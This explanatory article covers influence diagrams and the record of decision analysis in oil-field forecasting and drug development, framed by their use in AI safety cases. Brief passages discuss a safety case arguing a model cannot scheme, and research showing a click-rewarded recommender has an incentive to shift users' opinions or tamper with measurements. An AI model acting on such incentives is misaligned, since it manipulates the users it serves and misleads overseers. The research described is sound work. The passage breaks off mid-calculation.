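# What decades of applied decision analysis teach about formally modeling AI system incentives

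## What is an influence diagram, and why might an AI safety case contain one?

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each choice, a node for each uncertainty and a node for whatever the decision maker wants to maximise, with arrows joining them. Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute invented it in the 1970s as a tool for decision analysis, the practice of setting out alternatives, uncertainties and preferences explicitly and computing which option is best in expectation. Oil companies, drug companies and defence agencies have used it and related methods ever since. More recently, AI safety researchers have started using it to work out what an AI system stands to gain by observing, influencing or tampering with something.

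That job matters to a developer who wants to argue, usually in a safety case, that its system gains nothing by misbehaving. The UK Ministry of Defence's ASEMS guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), uses a defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear, defence and automotive engineers have relied on safety cases for six decades, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies the same definition to the most capable AI systems. AI developers already write safety cases. One from Google DeepMind argues that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developer's wishes, and outside reviewers published their objections in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's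 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

A safety case could include a formal model of an AI system's incentives as evidence. Whether that evidence should count for much is partly an empirical question, because people have risked money on models of this family for about fifty years.

### Nodes, arrows and three rules

*Decision Analysis for the Professional* (McNamee and Celona, 2008), a practitioners' textbook, uses a rectangle for a decision, an oval for an uncertain quantity (a chance node) and an octagon for the value. Other authors use different shapes. The decision maker has complete control over a decision node but none over a chance node, which has a probability distribution over its possible outcomes. The value node holds the quantity to maximise, which in business is usually money.

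An arrow's meaning depends on the kind of node it points to. An arrow into a chance node or a value node represents dependence, which means that the probabilities or the payoff at its head vary with what happened at its tail. An arrow into a decision represents information, which means that the decision maker will know the outcome at the tail when choosing. Neither kind of arrow has to be causal. McNamee and Celona would accept an arrow from sales in 2005 back to sales in 2003, because knowing the later figure would help someone estimate the earlier one. They even discourage readers from saying that one node "influences" another.

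Leaving an arrow out of an influence diagram is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow means only that two things may be related, while a missing arrow means that they aren't related in that way, whatever numbers someone later puts in. Shachter gives an example in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*. For years, the accepted model of contract bidding, published in 1956, contained an implicit and false assumption that a company that knows its own bid can learn nothing more about the contract's worth from its rivals' bids. Rivals' bids are informative because the company that wins an auction is more likely than the others to have overestimated the value of what it was bidding for. The mistake cost oil companies many extra millions of dollars on Gulf Coast leases before three analysts found it in 1971. An argument that an AI system gains nothing by influencing some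 variable also depends on missing arrows.

A diagram has to obey three rules, which the Handbook of Decision Analysis, in its appendix *Influence Diagrams*, lists by name:

- **No loops.** Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting node. Where price drives quantity and quantity drives price, the analyst draws a sequence of prices and quantities over time.
- **One value measure.** Every decision in the diagram aims at the same total. There can be several value nodes if they add up to one sum, but two people with different aims don't fit.
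- **No forgetting.** Whoever makes a later decision remembers all the earlier choices and everything known when making them.

The last rule is partly a description of the decision maker and partly a convenience. *A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy) discusses variants that drop the rule, because a decision maker with perfect memory can make a large problem impossible to solve exactly.

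### Working through a drilling decision

A common textbook example is an oil company deciding whether to drill. In a simplified version, drilling a well costs $20 million, and the well pays $100 million if there is oil and nothing otherwise. The company's geologists put the probability of oil at 0.3.

The diagram has three nodes: the decision to drill, the presence of oil, and profit. Arrows run from the first two to profit. No arrow runs from oil to the decision, because the company doesn't know whether there is oil when it chooses. No arrow runs from the decision to oil either, because drilling doesn't affect whether oil is there. Drilling has an expected value of 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10 million, and not drilling is worth zero, so the company should drill.

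Now add an arrow from oil to the decision, as if a clairvoyant had offered to tell the company what lies below. It would drill only when there was oil, and so expect 0.3 × 80 = $24 million. The $14 million difference is the value of perfect information. (The same figure comes from the other direction: the clairvoyant saves the company a wasted $20 million on the 70% of occasions when the well would have been dry.)

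No real survey can be worth more than that. Suppose a seismic test reads "promising" at 80% of sites with oil and at 20% of dry ones. The diagram gains a chance node for the test result, with an arrow from oil to the result (dependence) and another from the result to the decision (information). A company that drills only on a promising result expects 0.24 × 100 − 0.38 × 20 = $16.4 million, where 0.24 is the chance that the site has oil and the result is promising, and 0.38 is the chance of a promising result with or without oil. So the test is worth $6.4 million. A test that could not change the company's decision would be worth nothing.

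Everything so far took the 0.3 as given. The table shows what happens when it moves.

| Probability of oil | Expected gain from drilling | Best choice | Value of perfect information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.15 | −$5 million | don't drill | $12 million |
| 0.20 | zero | either | $16 million |
| 0.30 | $10 million | drill | $14 million |
| 0.60 | $40 million | drill | $8 million |

At a probability of 0.15, drilling has an expected loss of $5 million, so the recommendation changes to not drilling. The arithmetic is correct in every row, but the answer still depends on a probability that someone estimated.

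Decision analysts are open about this. McNamee and Celona describe three people assessing the same oil venture. The company president, relying on long experience, gives it a 20% chance of success. A technical expert who has just studied the seismic data gives it 60%. A worker at the site, who has just watched the oil come up, gives it 100%. According to the textbook, all three are right, because a probability describes a person's state of knowledge, not a property of the ground. With the costs above, the president would be indifferent about drilling, while the expert would expect to make $40 million.

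### The analyst's cycle

In practice, the calculation is a small part of the work. An analyst frames the problem, draws the diagram, elicits probabilities from people who know the subject, computes the best option and tests how much the answer changes when the inputs change. The analyst then usually repeats the process. McNamee and Celona recommend at least two or three rounds, with about half the time spent on the main pass and the rest on rough early versions, a final check and the presentations. They trace most serious failures to the framing step, where the most common errors are analysing the wrong problem and making the right one too complicated.

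Analysts use discussion and sensitivity testing to simplify an influence diagram. The diagram for a complex corporate decision may grow to 50 or 60 decisions and uncertainties, then shrink to 10 or 20 after discussion and to between 5 and 10 after testing. In the test, the analyst sets every uncertain quantity to a middle value, then moves each in turn to a low and a high value and records how much the result changes. The low value is the P10, which the quantity has a 10% chance of falling below, and the high value is the P90, which it has a 90% chance of falling below. Some oil industry sources swap the two labels. The analyst then gives full probability distributions to the quantities that change the result a lot and leaves the rest at their middle values. Quantities that tend to rise and fall together also have to be moved together in the test, because their combined effect can be large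 even when each one's effect is small.

The same exercise can settle an argument about what to do if it shows that one option is best under everyone's probabilities, even though they still disagree about those probabilities. Showing this would be useful in a safety case too, where the developer and its critics are unlikely to agree on the probabilities.

Before anyone supplies a number, the question has to pass the clarity test. It passes if someone who knew the future could answer it without asking what it means. McNamee and Celona, who call this the clairvoyance test, give the example of production costs in 2010. A clairvoyant would have to ask whether that meant 2010 dollars or today's, and whether to count depreciation. "Is there oil?" also fails, since a trace of oil is still oil, but "Will this well produce more than two million barrels in its first ten years?" passes.

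Safety cases can also fail the clarity test, which requires a claim to be defined well enough that a clairvoyant could judge it without asking what it means. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case objected that its top claim referred to a "model X" in a "deployment Y" without specifying either. The claim was also worded to mean that the model "could not" cause severe harm, whereas in the paper's abstract the claim was only that the model was almost certainly incapable of it.

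### How to tell whether a judged probability was any good

A dry well doesn't show that 0.3 was wrong. Decision analysts insist on separating good decisions from good outcomes. McNamee and Celona define a good decision as one that follows logically from the alternatives, information and values the decision maker had at the time, and some good decisions will turn out badly. This standard is fair to the decision maker, but it also means a bad forecaster can always blame bad luck.

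Scoring many judgments together removes the excuse. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If geologists give each of a hundred wells a 0.3 probability of striking oil, about thirty should strike it. Ranges can be checked the same way. Outcomes should fall between an expert's P10 and P90 about 80% of the time, and if only half of them do, the expert's ranges are too narrow. Calibration applies only to a set of forecasts, so the method needs a supply of resolved cases, which an oil company that drills every year has.

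### What users praised and what Pearl found missing

The founding paper, *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), circulated as a technical report in 1981 but did not appear in a journal until 2005. It presents the influence diagram as a formal description that a computer can process and people of any technical level can understand. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* places the technique's first use, in 1973, in US defence intelligence. Before then, analysts relied mainly on decision trees, which need a separate branch for every possible sequence of choices and events and soon become too large to fit on a page. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) credits the diagram with replacing much awkward tree manipulation with a single picture.

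The journal *Decision Analysis* published the old paper alongside assessments from several fields. In *Influence Diagrams*, Buede (2005), a working consultant, called the diagrams indispensable, almost as critical to him as a laptop. He used them to build models with clients, keep track of which probabilities he still needed, and explain results. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, also thought they worked best for communicating with people who aren't experts.

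Judea Pearl, whose own field had settled on Bayesian networks (graphs of uncertain quantities without the decisions and values), was less impressed. Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams*, complained that the original work lacked formal underpinning for the features that make such graphs useful to a computer, such as explicitly encoding which quantities are independent and drawing inferences efficiently. For that reason, he argued, it had only a mild effect on research into automated reasoning. Boutilier, in *The Influence of Influence Diagrams on Artificial Intelligence*, judged the effect on AI research substantial. The two views are compatible if Pearl had the machinery of inference in mind and Boutilier meant the diagram's use as a model of decision making, which is how his abstract describes it. The diagrams did later get a sound theoretical basis, which the Handbook of Decision Analysis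 credits to algorithms that Shachter published in 1986 and 1988.

Practitioners mostly praise influence diagrams as a way of holding a conversation. Bielza and colleagues describe a large diagram that specialists built for a public hospital in Madrid to manage jaundice in newborn babies. Aggressive treatments fell drastically, which the review attributes mostly to the reasoning that went into building the model and much less to the model's output. That is a good result for a hospital, but a safety case depends on the output being right, and a diagram can be missing an arrow even if building it taught its makers a lot.

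### From one's own decision to somebody else's

The driller's diagram records the company's own beliefs, such as the 0.3, and its own aim, which is the profit in the value node. Diagrams of AI incentives work differently. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the diagram to predict the behaviour of a machine learning system trained to maximise some objective, and describes this approach as inverting the usual perspective.

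One example from Everitt and colleagues is a system that chooses which posts to show a user and is rewarded for clicks. In the diagram, the posts are the decision and the clicks are the value. The user's opinions sit between them, because posts can change opinions and opinions affect what people click on. The system can therefore earn more reward by shifting the user's opinions, even though its designers would rather it didn't. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive, meaning that the agent can raise its utility by influencing the variable. The idea descends from the value of control in decision analysis, which is what a decision maker would pay a wizard to make an uncertain outcome turn out as they choose. For the oil well, it is $70 million, the $80 million profit if oil were certain minus the $10 million that drilling is already worth. That figure is only an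 upper limit on what any control could be worth, because the driller can't put oil in the ground, whereas a recommender system can change opinions.

Predictions of this kind need causal arrows, which the classic diagram doesn't guarantee. Shachter gives the example of a fuel tank, its gauge and a mission that requires a full tank. One graph has arrows from the tank to the gauge and to the mission. Another reverses the arrow between the tank and the gauge. The two graphs are equivalent as statements about probability. But anyone who read the second as cause and effect would wrongly conclude that tampering with the gauge can fill the tank, and that an agent that cares about the mission therefore has a reason to tamper. Everitt and colleagues assume that every arrow reflects the causal structure of the environment, and call the result a causal influence diagram. They then prove which incentives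 a given set of arrows permits.

The harder change is that someone else now makes the decision. In Shachter's example of a medical screening test, the patient draws treatment as a decision node. A clinic deciding whether to offer the test draws the same treatment as a chance node, because the patient will make that choice and the clinic can only assign probabilities to it. By that convention, an AI system's action would be a chance node in its developer's diagram. Everitt and colleagues keep it as a decision node and ask what an optimal policy would do, which commits the analyst to a view of what the system is maximising, what it can observe and how well it optimises.

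*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive, meaning that it derives what the agent has an incentive to do from a given causal graph, which someone still has to supply. A driller who writes "profit" in the value node is reporting their own aim, whereas a developer who writes "clicks" there knows that the training process rewarded clicks but is guessing that the trained system pursues them.

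## Did decision analysis improve forecasts and decisions in the oil industry?

The drilling example needed one probability and two payoffs. A real company deciding whether to develop an oil field needs a forecast of the field's oil production in each year of its life, and it has to commit the money before production starts. Norway's regulator has collected such forecasts since the 1990s, so researchers can compare them with actual production.

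That comparison tests the probabilistic forecasts that companies feed into a decision analysis, not influence diagrams themselves. A company can put bad numbers into a faultless diagram, and the Norwegian data don't show which companies drew one. Still, an analysis's recommendation depends on the forecasts used in it, as the driller's 0.3 showed.

### How a company commits to a field

The term "decision analysis" dates from 1966, but company forecasts were slow to change. *Production Forecasting* (Bratvold, Mohus and colleagues, 2020) gives a first-hand account of a major Norwegian development in the mid-1980s. The team forecast a single figure for each year, often to a computer's full numerical precision, and didn't use the word "uncertainty". By 2012 Statoil (now Equinor), which operates more Norwegian fields than any other company, required a thorough uncertainty analysis before any investment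 decision.

*Why are decisions for oil and gas projects not always made...* (Newman, Begg and Welsh, 2018) describes the series of gates that most oil companies now take a project through. A team first appraises the opportunity, then selects a development plan, then defines the plan in enough detail to estimate its cost. At each gate, managers should first ask whether they know enough to decide, and only then whether they want to go on. The last gate before construction is the final investment decision.

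The production forecast behind that decision often starts with a hundred or more three-dimensional models of the rock (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022, *Debiasing probabilistic oil production forecasts*). Engineers simulate oil flow through each model, and the spread of results gives them a P10, a mean and a P90 for each year. Analysts combine these with prices and costs to calculate the project's net present value, the sum of its discounted future cash flows.

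### Forecasts against production

Norwegian operators must send their forecasts to the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which keeps them confidential. Bratvold and colleagues got access on condition that they named no field or company. Their dataset covered 56 oil fields that Norway had approved between 1995 and 2017. When they compared forecast with actual output over the first four years, 32 of the fields had usable forecast ranges.

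They chose four years for two reasons. Early output matters most to a project's value, and companies later put more money into their fields, drilling wells that the original forecast never included. The researchers also moved each forecast to begin in the year when production really began, so that a late start wouldn't count against it. (Projects started 202 days late on average.)

Of the 32 fields, 27 (84%) produced less than the mean forecast, and about 30% produced less than half of it. Production fell below the P10 in 59% of fields, when it should have done so in only 10%. Only 31% of fields fell between their P10 and P90, where 80% should have. The share that exceeded their P90 was 10%, as it should have been, so almost all of the miscalibration came from fields that produced less than forecast.

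These figures are less certain than they look, for two reasons. Norway's early guidelines didn't specify which probabilities the low and high estimates should represent, so some of the older "P10s" may have represented other probabilities. The researchers also had to build each four-year range from yearly ones by adding the variances, which is correct only if a field's results in different years are uncorrelated. In most fields, a poor first year makes a poor second year much more likely, so the ranges the researchers scored were probably narrower than the ones the companies had in mind.

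Nesvold and Bratvold revisited the question using 71 fields, 66 of which had four years of production. They mostly used the companies' own cumulative forecasts, and the results were milder.

| After four years of production | If forecasts were well calibrated | Bratvold and colleagues, 32 fields | Nesvold and Bratvold, 66 fields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Produced less than the mean forecast | about 50% | 84% | almost 70% |
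| Produced less than the P10 | 10% | 59% | about 40% |
| Landed between P10 and P90 | 80% | 31% | about 50% |

The milder figures may make the companies' forecasts look better than they were. When an operator reported both yearly and cumulative forecasts, the cumulative P10 was usually the sum of the yearly P10s. Adding them makes the range too wide, because it assumes that a field with one bad year will have only bad years. The two methods therefore err in opposite directions, but both show that the forecasts were too high and too narrow.

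The shortfall was expensive. In their other paper on these fields, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias*, Nesvold and Bratvold (2022) discounted each field's output to the date of the investment decision. Over four years, the fields delivered an average of 76% of the forecast, or 69% including the effect of late starts. A project whose revenue was forecast to exceed its costs by 20% would lose money if all its revenue fell that far below forecast.

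### More modelling, same errors

Between 1995 and 2017, the yearly number of papers on probabilistic production forecasting grew by more than 600%, but the forecasts didn't improve to match. Bratvold and colleagues fitted a smoothed curve to production shortfalls by the year each field was approved. The shortfall was about half of the forecast in 1996, roughly zero in 2008, and about half again by 2017. The end of the curve is uncertain because the fields approved in 2015, 2016 and 2017 contributed only three, two and one years of output, respectively.

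The larger dataset also showed no sign of improvement. Nesvold and Bratvold derived corrections from fields that started producing between 1995 and 2013 and applied them to forecasts for fields that started later. The corrected forecasts were still too high, which suggests that optimism had grown. But the year of approval had no predictive power when they tested it alongside other features of the fields. There is therefore good evidence that forecasts did not improve, but not that they got worse. Slides published by the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate (2022) include the statement "As an industry we haven't gotten any better!"

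Neither team knew which method had produced which forecast, so they couldn't directly compare elaborate forecasts with crude ones. But they can show that the industry as a whole adopted more sophisticated methods and its forecasts stayed bad.

Engineers tend to blame a bad forecast on features of the particular field, such as complicated geology or too few test wells. Nesvold and Bratvold tested whether any such explanation applies in general. They collected 16 features of each field, including its size, water depth, reservoir complexity, number of appraisal wells and the oil price two years before approval. They then used several machine learning methods to predict which forecasts would turn out badly. None did better than guessing the average every time when tested on fields it hadn't seen. Reservoir quality was a possible exception, but the regulator updates its quality descriptions as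 production comes in, so that feature may contain some hindsight.

With only 66 to 71 fields, a modest effect could have gone undetected, but a strong effect of geology or size should have shown up. The data didn't cover the forecasters' competence or pay. The forecasters couldn't identify the bad forecasts either. In a 2011 study by Nandurdikar and Wallace, which Nesvold and Bratvold discuss, project teams rated 75% of their own forecasts good or excellent, and those forecasts did no better than the rest.

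### A forecast from nineteen abandoned fields

A reference class forecast starts from the record of similar past cases and ignores the details of the current one. Nesvold and Bratvold built theirs from 19 abandoned Norwegian fields, so each field's whole production history was known.

They first rescaled every history to the same length and the same total, leaving only the shape of how quickly output rose, peaked and declined. For a new field, they averaged the 19 shapes, giving more weight to fields of similar size. They got the mean forecast by stretching this average shape over the number of years a field of that size usually lasts and scaling it to the total volume the company expected to recover. They multiplied the mean by 0.4 (0.35 in the companion paper) to get the P10 and by 1.6 to get the P90.

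Suppose a company expects to recover 20 million cubic metres of oil from a field, and similar fields had produced 40% of their lifetime total by the equivalent of year four. A simple spreadsheet calculation then gives a reference forecast of 8 million cubic metres for the first four years, with a P10 of 3.2 million and a P90 of 12.8 million.

This beat the operators. Average production came out almost equal to the reference mean, and the ranges held about as many outcomes as they should. To compare whole forecasts, the researchers used a scoring rule from weather forecasting, the continuous ranked probability score. At every possible level of output, it takes the forecast probability that production will be at or below that level, compares it with 1 if production was and 0 if it wasn't, squares the gap, and adds up the squares. A perfect forecast scores zero, and both a miss and a vague range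 raise the score. After adjusting it so that big fields wouldn't dominate, they calculated

skill = 1 − (forecast's score ÷ reference forecast's score).

A skill score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means one no better than the reference forecast, and a negative score means a worse one. The operators' scores were negative from the second year of production to the tenth, and lowest in the early years, which matter most for value.

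Nesvold and Bratvold call the reference a "zero-skill" forecast, which slightly understates the skill involved. The total volume came from the company, and estimating it takes geologists. The 19 old fields replaced only the company's view of how fast the oil would flow and how uncertain that was. The multipliers of 0.4 and 1.6 were also rough estimates from past data, so the good performance of the ranges is less impressive than that of the mean. Equinor paid for the research, but as a large operator it had no obvious reason to want this result.

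The same paper also tried correcting the operators' forecasts instead of replacing them. For cumulative output after four years, the best correction multiplied the company's P10 by 0.42, its mean by 0.79 and its P90 by 0.99. The companies' high estimates were therefore about right, but their low estimates were much too high. With this correction, a forecast with a P10 of 5 million cubic metres, a mean of 10 million and a P90 of 15 million becomes about 2.1, 7.9 and 14.9 million.

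On fields not used to fit the correction, the corrected forecasts were well calibrated, but their skill was only just above zero. A range built from the company's mean alone, without its P10 and P90, worked about as well, so the hundred models of the rock had added almost nothing detectable to the central estimate.

Building a reference class requires finished cases that resemble the new one. Norway had nineteen such cases, but the developer of a new kind of AI system may have none.

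### Honest error or strategic misstatement?

Bratvold and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call delusion and deception. In delusion, forecasters are sincere, but they concentrate on the plan in front of them, treat the project as unique and overlook the many ordinary ways in which a schedule can slip or a reservoir can produce less than expected. In deception, forecasters knowingly give a high forecast because the project needs one to win approval, and they have often moved on before anyone can check it.

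Bad luck won't do as an explanation, because luck would have produced about as many pleasant surprises as unpleasant ones.

The narrow ranges suggest that the forecasting errors were at least partly honest. When Nesvold and Bratvold shifted all the forecasts down to remove the optimism, about the same share of outcomes still fell outside the ranges, but more of them were now above the P90. A team seeking approval has a clear motive to raise the mean but less reason to hide the chance of a very good result. People in psychological experiments also give ranges that are too narrow, even though they have no project to sell.

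The main evidence for deception is the oil price. Bratvold and colleagues found that forecasts were more optimistic after prices had been low, when a project would need higher production to look profitable. The price explained 5% of the variation in their smoothed curve when they compared the two in the same year, and 57% when they let the curve lag by three years. That sounds like a lot, but two slow-moving curves over some twenty years can easily line up by chance, particularly when the analyst tries several lags. In the later study, the oil price two years before approval was one of the 16 features that predicted nothing. (By then Nesvold and Bratvold were entertaining the opposite idea, that high prices might make forecasters optimistic.)

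Approved fields can also disappoint without any bias or dishonesty. Suppose forecasters' errors average out to zero over all the fields they assess. Companies develop the fields that look good, and an overestimated field is more likely to look good than an underestimated one, so the approved fields will disappoint on average. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and it works the same way as overbidding for leases. It would also produce the oil price pattern, because when the price is low, a field needs a more favorable forecast to look worth developing, and companies approve mainly the fields with the most flattering forecasts. The curse doesn't readily explain why the ranges stayed too narrow after the shift, but it means the price evidence can't establish deception.

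It seems unlikely that companies deceived the government by sending it rosier figures than they used themselves. Nesvold and Bratvold could compare the two sets of figures for 12 fields and found them almost identical, so if anyone was misled, the companies' own decision makers were too.

The remedies overlap whichever explanation is right. Bratvold and colleagues want companies to reward and promote forecasters for unbiased forecasts, to check projects against a reference class, and above all to keep score and give feedback. Weather forecasters do this, and over about the same period their seven-day forecasts became as accurate as their five-day ones had been. Companies could base bonuses on a scoring rule like the one above, since a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. This is harder in oil because a forecaster may have to wait six or seven years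 to learn the outcome, whereas a weather forecaster learns it the next week.

### Did the decisions get better?

In *From Uncertainty Quantification to Decision Making in the Oil and Gas Industry* (2008), Bickel and Bratvold asked 494 oil and gas professionals whether the industry had become better at quantifying uncertainty over the previous five years, and whether that had improved its decisions. The answer to the first question was a clear yes, but the answer to the second was a qualified no. Bickel and Bratvold attribute this gap to an assumption that decision makers mainly need more information.

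These are opinions, and the Norwegian figures suggest that respondents may have been too generous on the first question. They had little means of knowing, because an engineer can see uncertainty being quantified in more detail at work but can't judge calibration until someone collects the outcomes.

The same survey suggests that companies misdirected their effort. Bratvold (2013), in the slides *Decision-Making in Oil & Gas*, reports that 78% of respondents rated oil and gas prices an important source of uncertainty, second only to the subsurface at 82%. But only 29% wanted more than minor improvements in how companies model prices, compared with 47% for the subsurface. Many companies give their project teams a single price curve. The kind of sensitivity test that McNamee and Celona recommend would have put prices near the top of the list for further work.

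Companies also skip the method altogether. Newman and colleagues, at the University of Adelaide, interviewed 34 senior people in the industry and then collected 78 responses to an online survey. Of the survey respondents, 94% agreed that companies should use decision analysis for major project decisions, and 50% agreed that they do. Nearly all (97%) said the schedule often drives projects, and 55% said they rely mainly on experience and judgment. Many also didn't know the method as well as they thought. These factors explain the gap better than complexity does, since only 32% called the method complicated.

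The interviews support that last point. Decision analysts use a six-part checklist of decision quality that includes whether the alternatives are good enough and the information is reliable. Of the 19 interviewees who said they were familiar with it, none could name all six parts, three couldn't name any, and the average was 2.4. Yet 84% of the survey respondents said they regularly checked decision quality before deciding.

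The sample was mostly Australian, about two-thirds of it came from two companies, and the researchers recruited through people they knew, so it can't give a reliable rate of use for the whole industry. But people who agreed to a survey on decision analysis are probably more enthusiastic about it than most, which makes the 50% more striking.

Newman and colleagues cite conditions under which intuition based on experience deserves trust, including frequent practice on similar cases and quick, reliable feedback. Fire commanders meet these conditions, but someone who approves a handful of oil fields in a career, and learns years later how each turned out, does not.

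### The evidence in favour

Chevron is the usual success story, and even Bratvold, whose slides mostly list the industry's failings, puts it under "the good stuff". *Implementation of Decision Analysis* (Neal and Putt, 2010), written by two of the company's own analysts, describes twenty years of building the practice there. INFORMS (2014), the professional society for operations research, reported another award for Chevron, which had by then trained more than 25,000 employees. The award citation linked this to shareholder returns higher than its peers' over both five and ten years.

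Chevron's experience shows that a very large company can adopt decision analysis throughout and keep it up, but it provides little evidence about the returns. A company's share price depends on which fields it owns, the oil price and many other things, and a society of analysts choosing a company to honour was likely to pick one that was doing well.

A comparison across companies would be better evidence, and Simpson and colleagues published one in 2000 that linked the sophistication of oil companies' analysis to their performance. The link may not mean that analysis improved performance, since successful companies can afford more analysts and may be better managed in other ways too. Fiona Macmillan took up the same question in a doctoral thesis at the University of Aberdeen that year. Oil IT Journal's *Decision Making in upstream* reports her view that four decades of work on decision tools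 had produced no conclusive research on which of them work.

The largest estimate of decision analysis's value comes from outside the oil industry. In *The value of decision analysis at Eastman Kodak Company, 1990-1999*, Clemen and Kwit (2001) used the photography company's records to estimate that decision analysis had contributed around a billion dollars over the decade. Their estimate draws on many projects instead of one celebrated success, but measuring the contribution requires knowing what would have happened without the analysis, and no company has records of that. Kodak's 2012 bankruptcy filing doesn't refute the estimate, because the company might have done even worse without decision analysis.

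The method is hard to test because that reply is always available. SPE's *Would You Know a Good Decision if You Saw One?* points out that an exploration well can be worth drilling and still turn out dry. No single result should therefore count for or against the method. Bratvold complains that companies often reward outcomes anyway, instead of the quality of decisions.

The Norwegian studies partly avoid the problem by scoring many forecasts together. Bad luck could explain one field falling below its P10, but it is unlikely to explain 40% of fields doing so. The results are also evidence of poor decision-making by decision analysts' own standard, which includes reliable and unbiased information among the six parts of a good decision. Companies could have used the record of past shortfalls. It is harder to tell whether they chose the wrong fields. Better forecasts would probably have stopped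 some of the projects that went ahead, but nobody can observe how much oil a rejected field would have produced.

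## How have drug companies' probability estimates held up?

Drug companies can check their forecasts more often than oil companies can. Every clinical trial has a primary outcome, the measure its designers picked beforehand, and the drug either achieves the required result on it or doesn't. Companies run trials in a fixed order and decide after each one whether to pay for the next. A large company does this for many drugs at once, so if it records a probability before every trial, it will eventually have enough results to check its calibration.

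Phase 1 trials test whether a drug is safe in people, phase 2 trials are used to find the first signs that it works and to settle the dose, and phase 3 trials are meant to confirm the benefit. According to *Bayer New Drug Development Decision Making*, a teaching case based on a real project, about half of the drugs that companies test in animals go on to human trials, and about a quarter of those win approval.

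Stopping early saves a lot of money. Suppose a drug would be worth $1 billion if approved. Phase 2 costs $50 million and has a 30% chance of success, and phase 3 costs $200 million and has a 60% chance. A company that had to pay for both trials in advance would expect to lose $70 million (0.3 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 250 = −70). A company that can stop after a failed phase 2 would expect to gain $70 million (0.3 × (0.6 × 1,000 − 200) − 50 = 70). The right to stop is therefore worth $140 million, provided the company does stop when phase 2 fails.

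Drug companies also have far more finished cases to learn from than the 19 fields in the Norwegian reference class. *Improving the assessment of the probability of success* (Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial dataset of 7,956 drug programmes that reported trial results between 2007 and 2018.

### Bayer's clot-dissolving drug

In July 1999, managers at Bayer's biological products unit asked their new strategic planning department to evaluate BAY 57-9602, or Plasmin, a drug for dissolving blood clots in the legs. *How Bayer Makes Decisions to Develop New Drugs* (Stonebraker 2002) describes this as the unit's first decision analysis project, though Bayer's pharmaceutical division had used the method since the late 1980s. The first of six decisions was whether to begin animal testing. The rest covered the three phases of human trials, filing for approval, and launch.

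The influence diagram used net present value as its measure of value. The teaching case gives most detail on the cost of making the drug, which depended on capital depreciation, materials, labour, blood plasma, supplies, shipping, testing and the number of treatments. Arrows ran from the yield of the production process to the costs of materials, labour and plasma, because a higher yield lowers all three. An industrial engineer estimated the total manufacturing cost under six scenarios for the scale and yield of production. The evaluation also needed a cost, a duration and a probability of success for each stage of development, and market forecasts for eight countries.

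Team members supplied the estimates for the subjects they knew. The team had four research scientists, a clinician, a regulatory specialist, a production engineer, the industrial engineer and a marketer. Decision consultants collected the estimates and built the model, but team members had to defend their own estimates to the most senior decision makers.

They all estimated the prospects of the same hypothetical product, which Bayer defined in a target profile. Plasmin had to match existing drugs on clots dissolved after 24 hours and amputations after six months, and cut major bleeding from 10% of patients to 5%. Because these criteria were written down, "success" could pass the clarity test. If the profile changed, the consultants had to collect the estimates again.

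The consultants tested the model's sensitivity before they asked for probability ranges. In the classroom version, students elicit a P10, a median and a P90 for only the two uncertainties that matter most. The instructor's article, also called *Bayer New Drug Development Decision Making*, reports that one senior consultant with unlimited access to the experts finished the real project in three weeks. Similar projects usually take three or four months.

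Bayer approved the drug at the first decision point, though it might have done so even without the analysis. The clearest change was in how the unit made decisions. According to INFORMS's *Bayer Biological Products Uses Decision Analysis to Manage Drug Development* (2003), Stonebraker said the earlier method had done too little to forecast technical and market risks, and had favoured advocates with strong sales skills over those with a thorough analysis. He ran the new process and won a prize for it, so he wasn't neutral, but his complaint is plausible.

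Plasmin's development was slow. Bayer's patent, *Method of thrombolysis by local delivery of active plasmin*, passed to another company, Talecris. In 2009 the US regulator gave Plasmin orphan drug status, which rewards work on rare diseases (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, *Talecris Biotherapeutics Receives Orphan Drug Designation*, 2009). Bayer's team had listed that status as a possibility. A phase 2 trial ran from 2010 to 2014. The main dose dissolved more than half of the clot in 59% of patients. An existing drug did so in 89%, but only nine patients received it. Major bleeding occurred in 4.6% of Plasmin patients, close to the 5% target.

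Fifteen years after the analysis, the drug was still in phase 2, with encouraging results on bleeding and unclear results on clots. Trials may reveal bad forecasts sooner than oil fields do on average, but some drugs take longer to do so than any oil field in the Norwegian data.

### Four plans for every project

Bayer's analysis compared developing a drug with not developing it. SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, thought its teams were considering too few options. Sharpe and Keelin, a company manager and a consultant, described its solution in *How SmithKline Beecham Makes Better Resource-Allocation Decisions* (1998). Each project team had to develop at least four alternatives: the current plan, a plan that spent more, a plan that spent less, and a plan that ended the project while saving as much of its value as possible.

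The company also separated tasks that a project's champion would normally combine in a single presentation. Colleagues first reviewed the alternatives, then analysts valued them all by a common method, and finally senior managers chose which combination to fund. A team could still be too optimistic about its drug, but it had to show its assumptions to people who weren't yet arguing over the budget.

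Sharpe and Keelin reported that the resulting portfolio was worth about 30% more than the old one, with no extra spending. But that figure compares forecasts rather than results. It is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because the company chose the alternatives with the highest estimated values.

Smith and Winkler named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). To see how large it can be, suppose a company can fund one of three projects, each really worth $100 million. Its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $75 million, and it funds the project with the highest estimate.

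The gap between any two of these estimates averages 2 × 75/√π, or about $85 million. Three estimates form three pairs, and their three gaps always add up to twice the distance from the lowest estimate to the highest. That distance therefore averages 3 × 85/2, or about $127 million. Since errors are as likely to be high as low, the top estimate lies half of this distance above the true value on average:

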